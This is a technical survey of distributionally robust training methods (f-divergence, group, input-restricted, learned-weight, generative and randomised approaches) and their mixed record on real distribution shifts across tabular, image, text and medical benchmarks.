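Developers often fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on a large general data set and continue training it on their own examples. The argument can still apply to fine-tuned networks. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned all the networks in their experiments, and at standard settings these networks fit nearly all of their training data.

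However, fine-tuning may stop long before the network reaches the limit that the theory describes. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and language networks on four benchmarks. Within the usual number of passes through the data, they found no neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the network represents all examples in a class almost identically internally. When they retrained the last layer on held-out data, it approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly.

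Retraining only the last layer is a common way to correct a network that performs poorly on some groups. The developer freezes the rest of the network and fits a new linear classifier to its internal features, using examples that the network wasn't trained on. With few features and many examples, the classifier often can't fit every example, and then the zero-loss argument doesn't apply.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out how large the weights should be in this case. They assume squared loss and two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rarer class that gives both classes the same error rate is

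(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, that ratio is 4. The right weight is 5 with ten examples per feature (δ = 0.1) and 7 with five (δ = 0.2). When δ reaches 0.4, twice the rarer class's share, no finite weight balances the classes. Weighting can therefore fail well before the classifier has as many features as examples.

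Real networks may be further from that point than their size suggests. Stromberg and colleagues found that three dimensions captured 99% of the variation in one network's features on CelebA, and two were enough for images of planes and trucks. They used these smaller dimension counts to calculate δ. With 20 examples, the adjusted weights gave a clearly lower worst-class error on CelebA than the usual ratio.

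None of this work trained the last layer against an f-divergence ball. The closest method that Hill and colleagues examine is automatic feature reweighting, which needs no group labels on the examples used for retraining. It adjusts for class size and then multiplies each held-out example's weight by e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, this factor is about 25 times larger for an example with p = 0.1 than for one with p = 0.9. As in f-DRO, examples the network predicts poorly get more weight, but here the weights stay fixed during retraining.

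Hill and colleagues attribute most of this method's benefit to better balance between groups, because many of the badly handled examples belong to neglected groups. When they kept the original training set's group balance and dropped the method's weights, retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training. Like the weights in f-DRO, the method's weights would favour mislabelled examples.

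## Can restricting the shifts or randomising the classifier restore the benefit?

Restricting the shifts can restore the benefit, but only if the restriction stops the adversary from singling out the classifier's mistakes and still allows the shift that actually happens. The theorem also doesn't apply to randomised classifiers, though the gain from randomising is harder to put to use.

Restricting the shifts and randomising the classifier each break a condition of Theorem 1. If the adversary must give every example in a block the same weight, the worst-case error depends on each block's average loss, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected loss of a classifier that answers partly at random can also lie anywhere in that range. In both cases, the ordinary error rate no longer determines the worst-case error.

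### Naming the groups

In their 2018 paper, Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call structural. The user sorts the training data into groups and assumes that only the proportions of the groups will change. Write p_z for the share of group z in the training data, R_z for the classifier's average loss on that group, and w_z for the weight that the adversary gives the group. Training then solves

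minimise over θ the maximum, over all allowed weights w, of Σ p_z w_z R_z(θ)

The weights must meet the same constraints as before, with groups in place of examples, so Σ p_z f(w_z) must not exceed ρ.

For chi-square, as long as no weight hits zero, the adversary's best weights are

w_z = 1 + √(2ρ) × (R_z − R)/S

Here R is the overall average loss and S is the spread across groups, √(Σ p_z (R_z − R)²). The worst-case loss is then

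R + √(2ρ) × S

Filter B from the earlier language example misclassifies 5% of English messages and 55% of Spanish ones. Its overall error is 10% and its spread is 15 percentage points. At ρ = 0.5, the adversary gives Spanish messages a weight of 4 and English ones a weight of two-thirds. This raises the Spanish share from 10% to 40% and the overall error to 25%.

Any classifier with a 10% error rate has a zero-one loss with a variance of 0.09, and the unrestricted adversary, which can choose any shift in the full ball, can exploit all of that variance. The group adversary can exploit only the part that comes from differences between groups, which is 0.0225 for filter B and zero for a filter that is 10% wrong in both languages. Spreading errors more evenly across the groups can reduce this part, even if the total number of errors rises slightly.

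Hu and colleagues also trained the structural version on the eight data sets described earlier, with a KL radius of 0.5 and the class labels as groups. The table compares it with ordinary training and f-DRO. The last three columns give the highest error rate that a change in the class mix alone could cause within the radius.

| Data set | Error, ordinary | Error, structural | Worst class mix, ordinary | Worst class mix, f-DRO | Worst class mix, structural |
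|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Fourclass | 24.0% | 27.2% | 36.9% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| Phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

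Structural training did better than ordinary training under the worst class mix on seven of the eight data sets. On Satimage it raised the ordinary error by seven points without lowering the error under the worst mix. The trade-off looks good on Adult, where the ordinary model's error rises in a straight line from 15.3% to 30.4% as the class mix moves from the training mix to the ordinary model's worst one. The structural model's error never exceeds 19.1% over the same range, so that model is ahead once the mix has moved about a quarter of the way.

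Hu and colleagues ran a second test with finer groups. They merged the classes of four data sets into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. Satimage now showed a clear gain, as the error under the worst mix fell from 62.1% to 50.5%. On Letter, that error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but the ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

Both tests used the same groups, divergence and radius for training and evaluation. They show that, on held-out data, the method achieves what it optimises for, which f-DRO did not do for classification error. They can't show whether real shifts consist of changes in the class mix.

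Group DRO fits one classifier to all the named groups, but the best decision rule may differ between them. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) instead gives each group its own final layer on top of a shared network. Training minimises the loss of each final layer on its own group, plus a multiple of the worst loss of any final layer on any group. The group is usually unknown in deployment, so the method averages the outputs of all the final layers.

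Averaged over eight benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 57.6% with ordinary training, 59.9% with CVaR, 67.4% with group DRO and 69.5% with the new method. Group DRO therefore achieves 9.8 of the new method's 11.9-point gain over ordinary training. Reweighting with fixed weights reached 68.7%. To check whether averaging explained the improvement, Jeong and colleagues gave group DRO several final layers, but it reached only 67.8%. Considering more pairings therefore seems to help a little. But the extra pairings add no new data distributions, so the method depends on having the right groups as much as group DRO does.

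The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to choose the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping by class, by sub-category, or by the time and place of collection, because they expect data collected together to be likely to become more or less common together. If the company groups its messages by language, the method does not protect against weaknesses that affect every language equally. Suppose older users send 10% of the messages in each language, and the filter gets 55% of their messages wrong and 5% of everyone else's. The error rate is 10% in every language, so the worst case over language mixes is also 10%. If the company launches a service for older users, the error rate on that service will be 55%.

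Finer groups would catch more such weaknesses but give the adversary more freedom. With one message per group, the method is f-DRO again and the theorem applies in full. The method also assumes that the mix of messages within each group stays the same, so a new dialect of Spanish would break this assumption even if the company correctly predicted the rise in Spanish.

Sometimes a company can't record the relevant groups. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of US lenders, who may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

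### Fixing how inputs are labelled

Duchi and colleagues avoid naming groups by assuming instead that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. The adversary may pick any subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, but it has to take each input with its usual mix of labels. The worst-case loss is

minimum over η of { (1/α) × E_X[ max(E[loss | X] − η, 0) ] + η }

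This is the dual formula for CVaR, except that it averages the loss over each input's possible labels before picking out the worst inputs.

Suppose that for any message, one in ten staff members would choose the less common label, and the filter always predicts the more common one. With α = 10%, the ordinary CVaR adversary keeps only the messages that got the less common label, so the worst-case error is 100%. The restricted adversary can't separate those messages from the rest, so the worst-case error is 10%, the same as the average error.

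Restricting the shifts to the inputs makes no difference when the input determines the label, as Duchi and colleagues note, because the adversary can still pick out the misclassified inputs. Input-only robustness also offers no benefit when the choice of models is unlimited, because if the labelling is fixed, the Bayes classifier has the lowest expected error on every input and is therefore best for every mix of inputs. It matters for models that are too simple to do well on every input and have to favour some over others.

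A small regression problem shows how the restricted adversary behaves. The model is a straight line through the origin, and the outcome is the absolute value of the input, plus large random noise for the 85% of points with positive inputs. Ordinary training fits the positive side with a slope of 1, which gives an average absolute error of 0.80 there and 1 on the negative side. Full robust training concentrates on the points with the highest losses, which are mostly noisy points on the positive side. Because noise averages out at each input, it does not affect the restricted adversary, which puts its weight on the minority of points with negative inputs, where the ordinary line fits poorly.

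The expected loss at each input is hard to estimate. If several annotators label every message, the company can average their labels. Usually it has only one label per message, so it can't distinguish a message's expected loss from its actual loss. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes gradually as the input changes, so the adversary has to give similar inputs similar weights. A constant L sets how fast the weights may change. At L = 0 all the weights are equal and the method is ordinary training, while at L = ∞ it is full robust training. Intermediate values can help even when labels are certain, because the adversary can no longer give one misclassified message much more weight than similar messages that the filter classifies correctly.

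In theory, the method needs a lot of data and computation under this assumption. With d input features and n training examples, the bound on the gap between the method's objective and its best achievable value shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)). At 50 features, halving that bound would take about two quadrillion times as much data. The training problem also has an extra variable for every ordered pair of examples, so a million messages would add a trillion variables.

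The method did much better in simulations than guaranteed. With 50 features and more than 1,000 examples, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than either ordinary or full robust training. In another simulation, the minority made up 15% of the data, but Duchi and colleagues trained with α = 0.3 because users rarely know the true proportion. For every size of worst-off group they tested, the loss was at most 1.2 times that of an oracle model designed with knowledge of the two groups. Ordinary and full robust training had much higher losses on the worst-off inputs. These simulations measured absolute error in regression, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

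Duchi and colleagues consider a fixed labelling reasonable when annotators label from the inputs alone, as they do for the message filter. Even there, the labelling would change if the company revised its policy on what counts as harmful. A fixed labelling is less reasonable when unrecorded factors affect the outcome. For example, income and location may affect whether an offender reoffends, and they may vary between groups. An extended version of the method lets unrecorded factors change the expected loss by up to a set amount, and it approaches full robust training as that amount grows.

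### Learning the weights

Another way to restrict the adversary is to make it a neural network. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig first tried this in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), using a generative model of text as the adversary. This method requires a model that can compute the exact probability of each example, and they tested it only on language tasks. They suggested modelling the ratio between the shifted and original probabilities instead, and did so in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022).

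The adversary in the newer method reads an example and its label and outputs a score. Within each training batch, an example's weight r is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch. The classifier adjusts its parameters to lower, and the adversary to raise, the quantity

Σ rᵢ × lossᵢ − τ × Σ rᵢ ln rᵢ

The second term is a KL penalty, and τ sets its strength. The classifier and adversary update simultaneously, one step at a time. Because the adversary must compute its weights from the content of the examples, emphasising a recognisable kind of example should be easier than emphasising a scattered set of mistakes. The adversary can still weight the same message differently under each of its two labels, so it allows changes in labelling as well as in inputs.

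Michel and colleagues tested the method on two text and two image data sets. BiasedSST contains film reviews in which the meaningless opening "So," usually goes with a positive label. FDCL18 contains tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with groups based on label and dialect. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
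|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% | 19.6% | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| Chi-square | 4.7% | 15.7% | 68.5% | 41.8% |
| CVaR | 24.4% | 11.2% | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| KL | 28.1% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Learned weights | 50.7% | 53.5% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Training with known groups | 67.7% | 55.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

The method's gains on the text data are large. On FDCL18 it came within two points of training with known groups, although average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.6%. On Waterbirds its lead over KL is no larger than the variation between runs, and on CelebA it closed only about a third of the gap to training with known groups.

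Only the known-groups row used group labels to choose settings or decide when to stop. Michel and colleagues saved the classifier and the adversary at regular intervals and kept the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss against all the saved adversaries. They used the zero-one loss for this step because it gave better results. With the full f-divergence ball, this step would have been equivalent, by Theorem 1, to picking the classifier with the fewest errors on the validation data.

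They attribute the gains to a neural network's limited ability to single out wrong labels. To test this, they gave random labels to a random 10% of BiasedSST training examples. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points with KL, CVaR and chi-square training, but by only about 5 with learned weights.

However, a large enough network could in principle learn to single out individual mistakes and behave like the unrestricted adversary. Michel and colleagues suspected that this doesn't happen in practice because the classifier changes too quickly for the adversary to keep up. In a small experiment with linear classifiers, they updated the adversary several times for each classifier update. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of adversary updates rose, and it fell further with larger adversaries.

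So the method works partly because the adversary fails to solve its optimisation problem. The method can still be used, but the result is hard to interpret. The restriction on the shifts depends on the network's size, the training schedule and the batch size, and nobody can write down the set of shifts that the final classifier protects against.

### Generating the shifted data

Generative shift sets restrict the adversary to data that a generative model can produce. Wen and Yang applied their method, introduced in the section on wide shift sets, to handwritten digits. They trained very small classifiers on 4,096 MNIST images and tested them on MNIST, on digits from US postal mail (USPS), and on versions of both with added noise or missing patches. Their generative model was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Since the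 adversary can change only the parameters of the reconstruction, it alters many images together and can't simply raise the weight of the misclassified ones.

| Test data | Ordinary training | KL | Generative set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.6% | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| USPS | 60.2% | 63.9% | 71.8% |
| Average of eight test sets | 62.0% | 65.3% | 71.5% |
| Lowest of eight test sets | 42.4% | 45.4% | 50.6% |

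A gain of nearly 12 points on USPS with almost no loss on MNIST is a good result, and a guarantee over a KL ball would not cover it because the USPS digits are new inputs. But the classifiers had only eight hidden neurons, and Wen and Yang do not report how much the results varied between runs. Their method also perturbs the compressed images slightly during training, so some of the gain may come from more varied training images and not from the worst-case search, though simply adding noise to the training images reached an average of only 66.2%.

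### Answering at random

A company could keep the f-divergence ball unchanged and randomise the classifier instead. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues train several models and pick one at random for each prediction. The expected zero-one loss on a message is then the probability of picking a model that misclassifies it. The adversary knows all the models when it chooses its weights, but not which one will be picked.

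They give an example with five models. Each is 90% accurate, and no two misclassify the same message. Any one model has a 100% error rate on its worst tenth of messages, because that tenth consists of its mistakes. If the company picks among the five at random, the average error is still 10%, but no message has more than a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer, so the expected error on the worst tenth is only 20%. In a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, random picking also lowers the worst-case error, from 40% to 20%.

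Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error. No weight can exceed 1/α, so a classifier with average error p has a worst-case error of at most p/α, and never more than 100%. A deterministic classifier always reaches the lower of these two limits, while a randomised one may stay below both.

The comparison holds the average error equal, which the company has no reason to do. In the five-model example, at least four models are correct on any given message, so a majority vote gets every message right. The vote is deterministic and has a worst-case error of zero at any radius. The example therefore doesn't show that randomising beats the best deterministic rule the company could build from the same models.

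The same objection applies to the training guarantee. Zhai and colleagues assume a learning algorithm that can find a model with a weighted error of at most g for any weighting of the training data. They prove that picking uniformly at random among enough such models gives a CVaR barely above g at every α. At the smallest α, no training example has an error probability much above g. If g is comfortably below 50%, more than half of the models classify any given training example correctly, so a majority vote makes no training errors.

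If g is 50% or more, randomising can beat every deterministic rule, but the randomised rule may not be one that anyone would want to use. With two categories, a filter that ignored the message and tossed a coin would have an expected error of 50% under every reweighting. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, this is better than the 60% worst-case error of the ten-message filter from the first section, even though that filter is wrong only 20% of the time before any reweighting.

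Zhai and colleagues trained 50 or 100 networks in sequence on each of four data sets (COMPAS, CelebA, and the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In training each new network, they gave more weight to the examples that earlier ones had got wrong. They then optimised the probability of picking each network to minimise the CVaR error on validation data. For small α, the randomised classifier had a much lower CVaR error on test data than a single ordinary network. For large α, the two errors were nearly the same, because the optimisation put almost all the probability on the first network, which was trained in the ordinary way.

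The theorem rules out this improvement for any deterministic classifier with the same average error, so the experiments confirm that randomising changes the worst case. Average error was no better than with ordinary training, and accuracy on the majority fell as the worst-off examples improved. Training 30 networks took three to six times as long as training one. The experiments compared random picking with a single network but not with a majority vote, so they don't show whether the company should randomise or just combine the models. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR may not do best on its worst group.

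They also point out that people can game a random classifier by trying again. Someone whose credit card application fails could resubmit it until a more lenient model assesses it. If one of the five filters misses a harmful message, a user who sends it five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once.

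## How has f-divergence training done on real shifts?

On real shifts, f-divergence training has not consistently beaten ordinary training. It has helped in some tasks with reliable labels and in some tasks where models are scored on something other than their number of errors. In the largest comparisons, which use tabular data such as census records, it has mostly failed to beat good ordinary models.

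### Which shifts occur in practice

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a testbed of natural shifts in tabular data, such as moving a model from one place to another. The November 2024 version had five data sets and 60,000 configurations (a configuration is a method with one choice of settings). The August 2025 revision has eight data sets, 172 pairs of training and deployment distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations.

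They sorted the shifts with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which splits a rise in error into parts. The method uses a hypothetical "shared" distribution of inputs that are common in both training and deployment. It then changes the inputs and the labelling one at a time. Suppose a message filter has an error rate of 10% in training and 22% in deployment.

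| Inputs | How inputs are labelled | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | as in training | 10% | |
| Shared | as in training | 12% | 2 points |
| Shared | as in deployment | 19% | 7 points |
| Deployment | as in deployment | 22% | 3 points |

Here 7 of the 12 points come from a label-relation shift, meaning the same messages now get different labels. Another 2 come from familiar messages that are harder than average, and 3 from messages that were rare or absent in training. Nobody can sample from the shared distribution directly, so the method estimates the two middle rows by reweighting real data.

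In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that about 80% of the 169 pairs in their testbed suffered mainly from label-relation shifts, although most research on shift concerns changes in the inputs.

An f-divergence ball contains some shifts in how labels depend on features, but it gives little protection when the best prediction changes. Suppose 30% of people with a certain job and education earn over $50,000 in one state, and 70% do in another. The best prediction for them is "under" in the first state and "over" in the second. Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues implies that robust training of a flexible model in the first state still leads to a prediction of "under". A larger radius only makes the model less confident in that prediction. If nobody in this group earned over $50,000 in the training data, no KL or chi-square ball around that data contains the second state.

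Liu and colleagues report that the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that their performance varied a lot between types of shift. The type of model and the way of choosing hyperparameters had a larger effect than the set of shifts used in robust training or the radius of that set. One of the model types was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Users will therefore probably gain more from comparing model types and ways of choosing hyperparameters than from choosing between KL and chi-square.

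Choosing a model is also harder under these shifts. Accuracy on the training distribution tracked accuracy in deployment only when the shift was mainly in the inputs. When the labelling changed a lot, the model that was most accurate on the training distribution was often not the most accurate in deployment, whether or not it was trained robustly.

### Scores on five tabular benchmarks

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compares its own new method with 30 existing ones. A tabular foundation model learns from many tables in advance. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, without changing its parameters.

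Their five main data sets each have about 12,000 to 49,000 rows. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult), whether a bank customer takes up an offer (Bank), whether a credit card client defaults (Default), whether a shopping session ends in a purchase (Shoppers), and whether a taxi ride lasts more than half an hour (Taxi). A sixth data set, ACS Income, has census records from separate US states.

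Kim and colleagues score classifiers by mean group accuracy and worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by an attribute and the label together. In the Adult data, for example, sex and the income label give four groups: men and women who earn over $50,000, and men and women who don't. Mean group accuracy counts the four groups equally, however many people each contains, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. Kim and colleagues calculate both scores for each of several attributes, then average each score across the attributes. Both scores can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. In the Shoppers data, about 85% of sessions end without a purchase, so a classifier that always predicts "no purchase" has an ordinary accuracy of about 85%, a mean group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

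Each cell below gives mean group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. The ACS columns average three settings each.

| Method | Five data sets | ACS, same state | ACS, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.1 / 44.7 | 77.9 / 63.7 | 77.2 / 62.6 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 / 46.0 | 79.1 / 66.1 | 78.2 / 64.3 |
| Chi-square | 70.0 / 47.8 | 75.9 / 65.0 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| CVaR | 69.1 / 45.6 | 76.1 / 66.4 | 73.6 / 60.9 |
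| KL | 69.0 / 43.2 | 76.7 / 65.0 | 74.8 / 61.2 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 76.5 / 71.8 | 79.8 / 78.0 | 79.0 / 76.0 |

Across the five data sets, chi-square training beats the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy by about three points. It is ahead on four of the five, and the lead is larger than would be expected from the variation between training runs. CVaR training is one point ahead of the ordinary network and KL training is behind it, but both differences are within that variation. KL training's worst-group accuracy varied especially widely on the Taxi data, with a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs. All three robust methods have a lower mean group accuracy than the ordinary network.

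The methods in these comparisons were not all run or tuned the same way. Kim and colleagues ran the ordinary network and XGBoost themselves but copied the chi-square, CVaR and KL scores from *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They don't say how the radius was chosen or whether group labels were used. Among the methods they ran themselves, they chose XGBoost's settings by average log loss on validation data but group DRO's by accuracy on the worst known group. This difference may explain part of group DRO's large lead.

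Only the last column of the table involves a real shift. In the other two, the training and test data come from the same datasets, and the worst-group score indicates how the model would do if all the data came from one group. Real shifts are usually smaller. Kim and colleagues prove that if only the mix of groups changes, the average loss can change by at most the share of the data that moves between groups times the gap between the best and worst groups' losses. For example, if two groups have error rates of 5% and 55%, moving 10% of the data from one to the other changes the overall error by 5 points.

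The last column shows results for models trained in one state and tested in another: Arizona to Massachusetts, Massachusetts to Michigan, and Michigan to Arizona. The robust methods lost the small advantage they had within a state. Their worst-group accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 points below the network's, a gap close to the noise. Their mean group accuracy was 2.4 to 3.8 points lower, a gap clearly larger than the noise. They also did worse than XGBoost on both measures.

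### The same model with different radii

A more controlled test in the same paper changes only the training objective. Kim and colleagues took TabPFN, a tabular foundation model with about 53 million parameters, and froze all but 8,320 of them. Those 8,320 parameters adjust how much attention the model gives each labelled row when it predicts the label of a new row. Kim and colleagues trained them with the chi-square objective at several radii, using the same divergence convention as the examples above.

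The second column of the table shows how concentrated the adversary's weights are. If the adversary spread its weight evenly over only a share s of the data, the squared weights would average 1/s. In a chi-square ball, they average 1 + 2ρ when the adversary uses the whole radius, so the weights are as concentrated as if training used only a share 1/(1 + 2ρ) of the examples.

| Radius ρ | Effective share of the data | Worst group, five data sets | Worst group, ACS Income |
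|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 100% | 47.3% | 65.3% |
| 0.44 | 53% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| 2.25 | 18% | 37.8% | 59.4% |
| 16 | 3% | 37.2% | 59.6% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 37.1% | 60.1% |

No positive radius improved the worst group's accuracy, and the larger ones lowered it by about ten points on the five data sets. Income and credit default are partly unpredictable from the recorded features, so the rows with the highest losses include many people whose outcomes differed from those of similar people. At a radius of 2.25, training relies on the equivalent of 18% of the rows, and the linear model of Adult in the 2018 experiments misclassified about 15%. Training at that radius can therefore put most of its weight on errors that no model could have avoided.

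Kim and colleagues used larger radii than are needed to protect minority groups. For a fraction α, they set the radius to ρ = (1/α − 1)², but a radius of (1/α − 1)/2 is enough to cover every group with share α. For a 10% group, that is 4.5 instead of 81. However, 4.5 lies between two tested radii that both performed badly. They did not test radii below 0.44, which might give a small gain.

Their own method trains the same 8,320 parameters against a much narrower set of shifts. It clusters the training rows within each label, using TabPFN's internal representation of them, and runs group DRO on the clusters. It needs no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Worst-group accuracy on the five data sets was 72.6%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary training of the same parameters.

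That is a very large difference for a change of objective, and some of it probably reflects how well the method fits the test. The test groups are defined by an attribute and the label, and the clusters also split the data by label. The method also stops training when accuracy on the worst validation cluster stops improving, while ordinary training has no such rule. Weighting the two classes equally while fine-tuning the whole model reached only 48.4%, so class weights don't seem to account for the gain.

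Worst-group accuracy also fell as the number of clusters per class increased, from 72.6% with two clusters to 68.4% with four, 63.9% with six and 61.4% with eight. This is roughly consistent with finer groups giving the adversary more freedom to pick out errors, though smaller clusters also make each group's loss harder to estimate. On ACS Income within a state, more clusters did no harm.

The method didn't always help under a real shift, either. When Kim and colleagues trained it on data from Massachusetts and tested it on data from Michigan, its worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 71.9% for TabPFN without adaptation. It reached 76.4% when it used the true groups instead of clusters, so they suspect that the clusters didn't match the groups that mattered in Michigan.

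### Earlier comparisons with tree models

Much of the early work on robust training compared robust neural networks with ordinary ones. This is a weak test for tabular data, because tree models are often better than both. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular data sets to see how well each method performed on subgroups. They found that tree models did well even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

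*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) tested shifts rather than subgroups. It introduced 15 binary classification tasks from areas such as finance, education and health care, each with its own shift, and compared tabular models with robust learning methods. Models that were more accurate before the shift were generally more accurate after it. Some robust methods lost less accuracy under the shift, but they were less accurate before it.

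A smaller drop in accuracy under shift doesn't by itself make a classifier better. Suppose an ordinary filter falls from 90% to 84% and a robust one from 85% to 82%. The robust filter's drop is half as large, but the company is still better off with the ordinary one because it is more accurate after the shift. Studies that report only the size of the drop can make a poor method look good.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a link between accuracy before and after the shift, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. The types of shift may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues found the same link where changes in the inputs dominated, but not where the labelling changed.

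### Where the method has helped

Duchi and Namkoong report better results from real data on three kinds of task: generalising to subpopulations that the method cannot identify, distinguishing closely related categories, and avoiding very large losses. In one experiment, they mixed handwritten digits with a small share of typewritten ones. The robust classifiers did better on the typewritten digits, with little loss of accuracy on the handwritten ones. In another, they used photographs of 120 dog breeds and looked at the breeds on which the model did worst.

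The digits are close to an ideal case for f-DRO. The labels are almost always right, so a high loss usually means an unfamiliar style rather than a labelling error. The typewritten digits were rare and had high losses, so the adversary gave more weight to the right examples. The classifiers were also so simple that fitting some examples better meant fitting others worse. This resembles the dialect example in the section on smooth losses.

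Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a shift that the model itself causes. Users who get poor service tend to leave, so the next round of training data contains fewer people like them, and the next model serves them even less well. In each period, the size of a group is

(current users × share who stay) + new arrivals

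Suppose 90 majority users and 10 minority users join a service each month. If 90% of the majority and 80% of the minority stay from one month to the next, the groups settle at 900 and 50 users. The minority makes up 10% of arrivals but only about 5% of users. If the model then gets worse for the minority and only 70% of them stay, their share falls below 4%.

Hashimoto and colleagues trained against a chi-square ball large enough to cover the smallest group, which limits every group's loss in each round. They proved that this can prevent the downward spiral under certain conditions and gave examples where ordinary training fails.

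They also ran a user study in which workers recruited online typed text with an autocomplete system, in either African American English or standard American English, and rated their satisfaction. Robust training raised satisfaction among the minority group. Results from real users are rare in this literature. The long-run effect is less certain because they simulated it from the ratings rather than observing people leave a service.

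A third favourable case comes from medical imaging. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues (2022) trained networks to outline parts of the fetal brain and brain tumours in MRI scans. Their method picks each training scan with a probability proportional to exp(β × its most recent loss), which gives the same weights as a KL adversary. With β = 10, a scan with a loss of 0.5 is picked about 20 times as often as one with a loss of 0.2. They report that adding this method to a state-of-the-art training pipeline improved results on unusual anatomy and on scans made with different imaging protocols.

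The theorem about counted errors doesn't apply to this task, because researchers usually score an outline by how much it overlaps with an expert's, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. Even if they counted mislabelled points instead, each scan would act as a group. The adversary would have to give every point in a scan the same weight, so it couldn't put more weight on only the mislabelled ones.

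### Preference training for language models

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of replies in which a person has marked the one they prefer. The people who use the chatbot may have different preferences from the people who supplied the labels. *DRO–REBEL* (2025) addresses this with KL, chi-square and Wasserstein sets around the preference data, and reports strong worst-case performance on three benchmarks, including against earlier robust methods. One of the benchmarks uses ArmoRM, a model that rates replies on several numerical scales. These ratings are not error counts, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and higher ratings are not evidence that f-DRO reduces errors. Hanselle and colleagues counted errors in predicting which reply people prefer, and found that KL reweighting made no difference.

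### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could matter, as the table shows.

| Study | What changes after training | Ordinary baseline | f-DRO against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and Namkoong, digits | a rare style becomes common | same simple model | better on the rare style |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | dissatisfied groups leave | same type of model | higher minority satisfaction |
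| Fidon and colleagues | anatomy, imaging protocol | state-of-the-art network | better on unusual scans |
| Liu and colleagues | mostly the labelling | several types, including trees | no better |
| Kim and colleagues, new state | inputs and labelling | network and trees | no better, and lower on average |

The kind of shift partly explains the pattern. The favourable studies mostly involve examples that are rare in the training data, so it makes sense to give those examples more weight. When the labelling changes, the training data may have no examples of the new labelling to upweight.

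Unpredictable labels probably explain more. Duchi and Namkoong's digit classifiers tolerated a chi-square radius of 50, while a radius of 2.25 damaged TabPFN. The models also differ, so the comparison is not clean, but the explanation fits the experiments behind DORO, in which wrong labels made robust training unstable. It also fits the 2018 experiments, in which f-DRO raised the error rate on all eight data sets.

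Tuning can change whether f-divergence training appears to help on a given data set. In the DORO experiments on CelebA, chi-square training raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and CVaR raised it by 12. When Michel and colleagues trained on CelebA, chi-square raised it by less than 2 points and CVaR lowered it by 4. The DORO team used group labels to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, while Michel and colleagues did not. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the large gap in results suggests that much of the gain in the DORO experiments came from using group labels.

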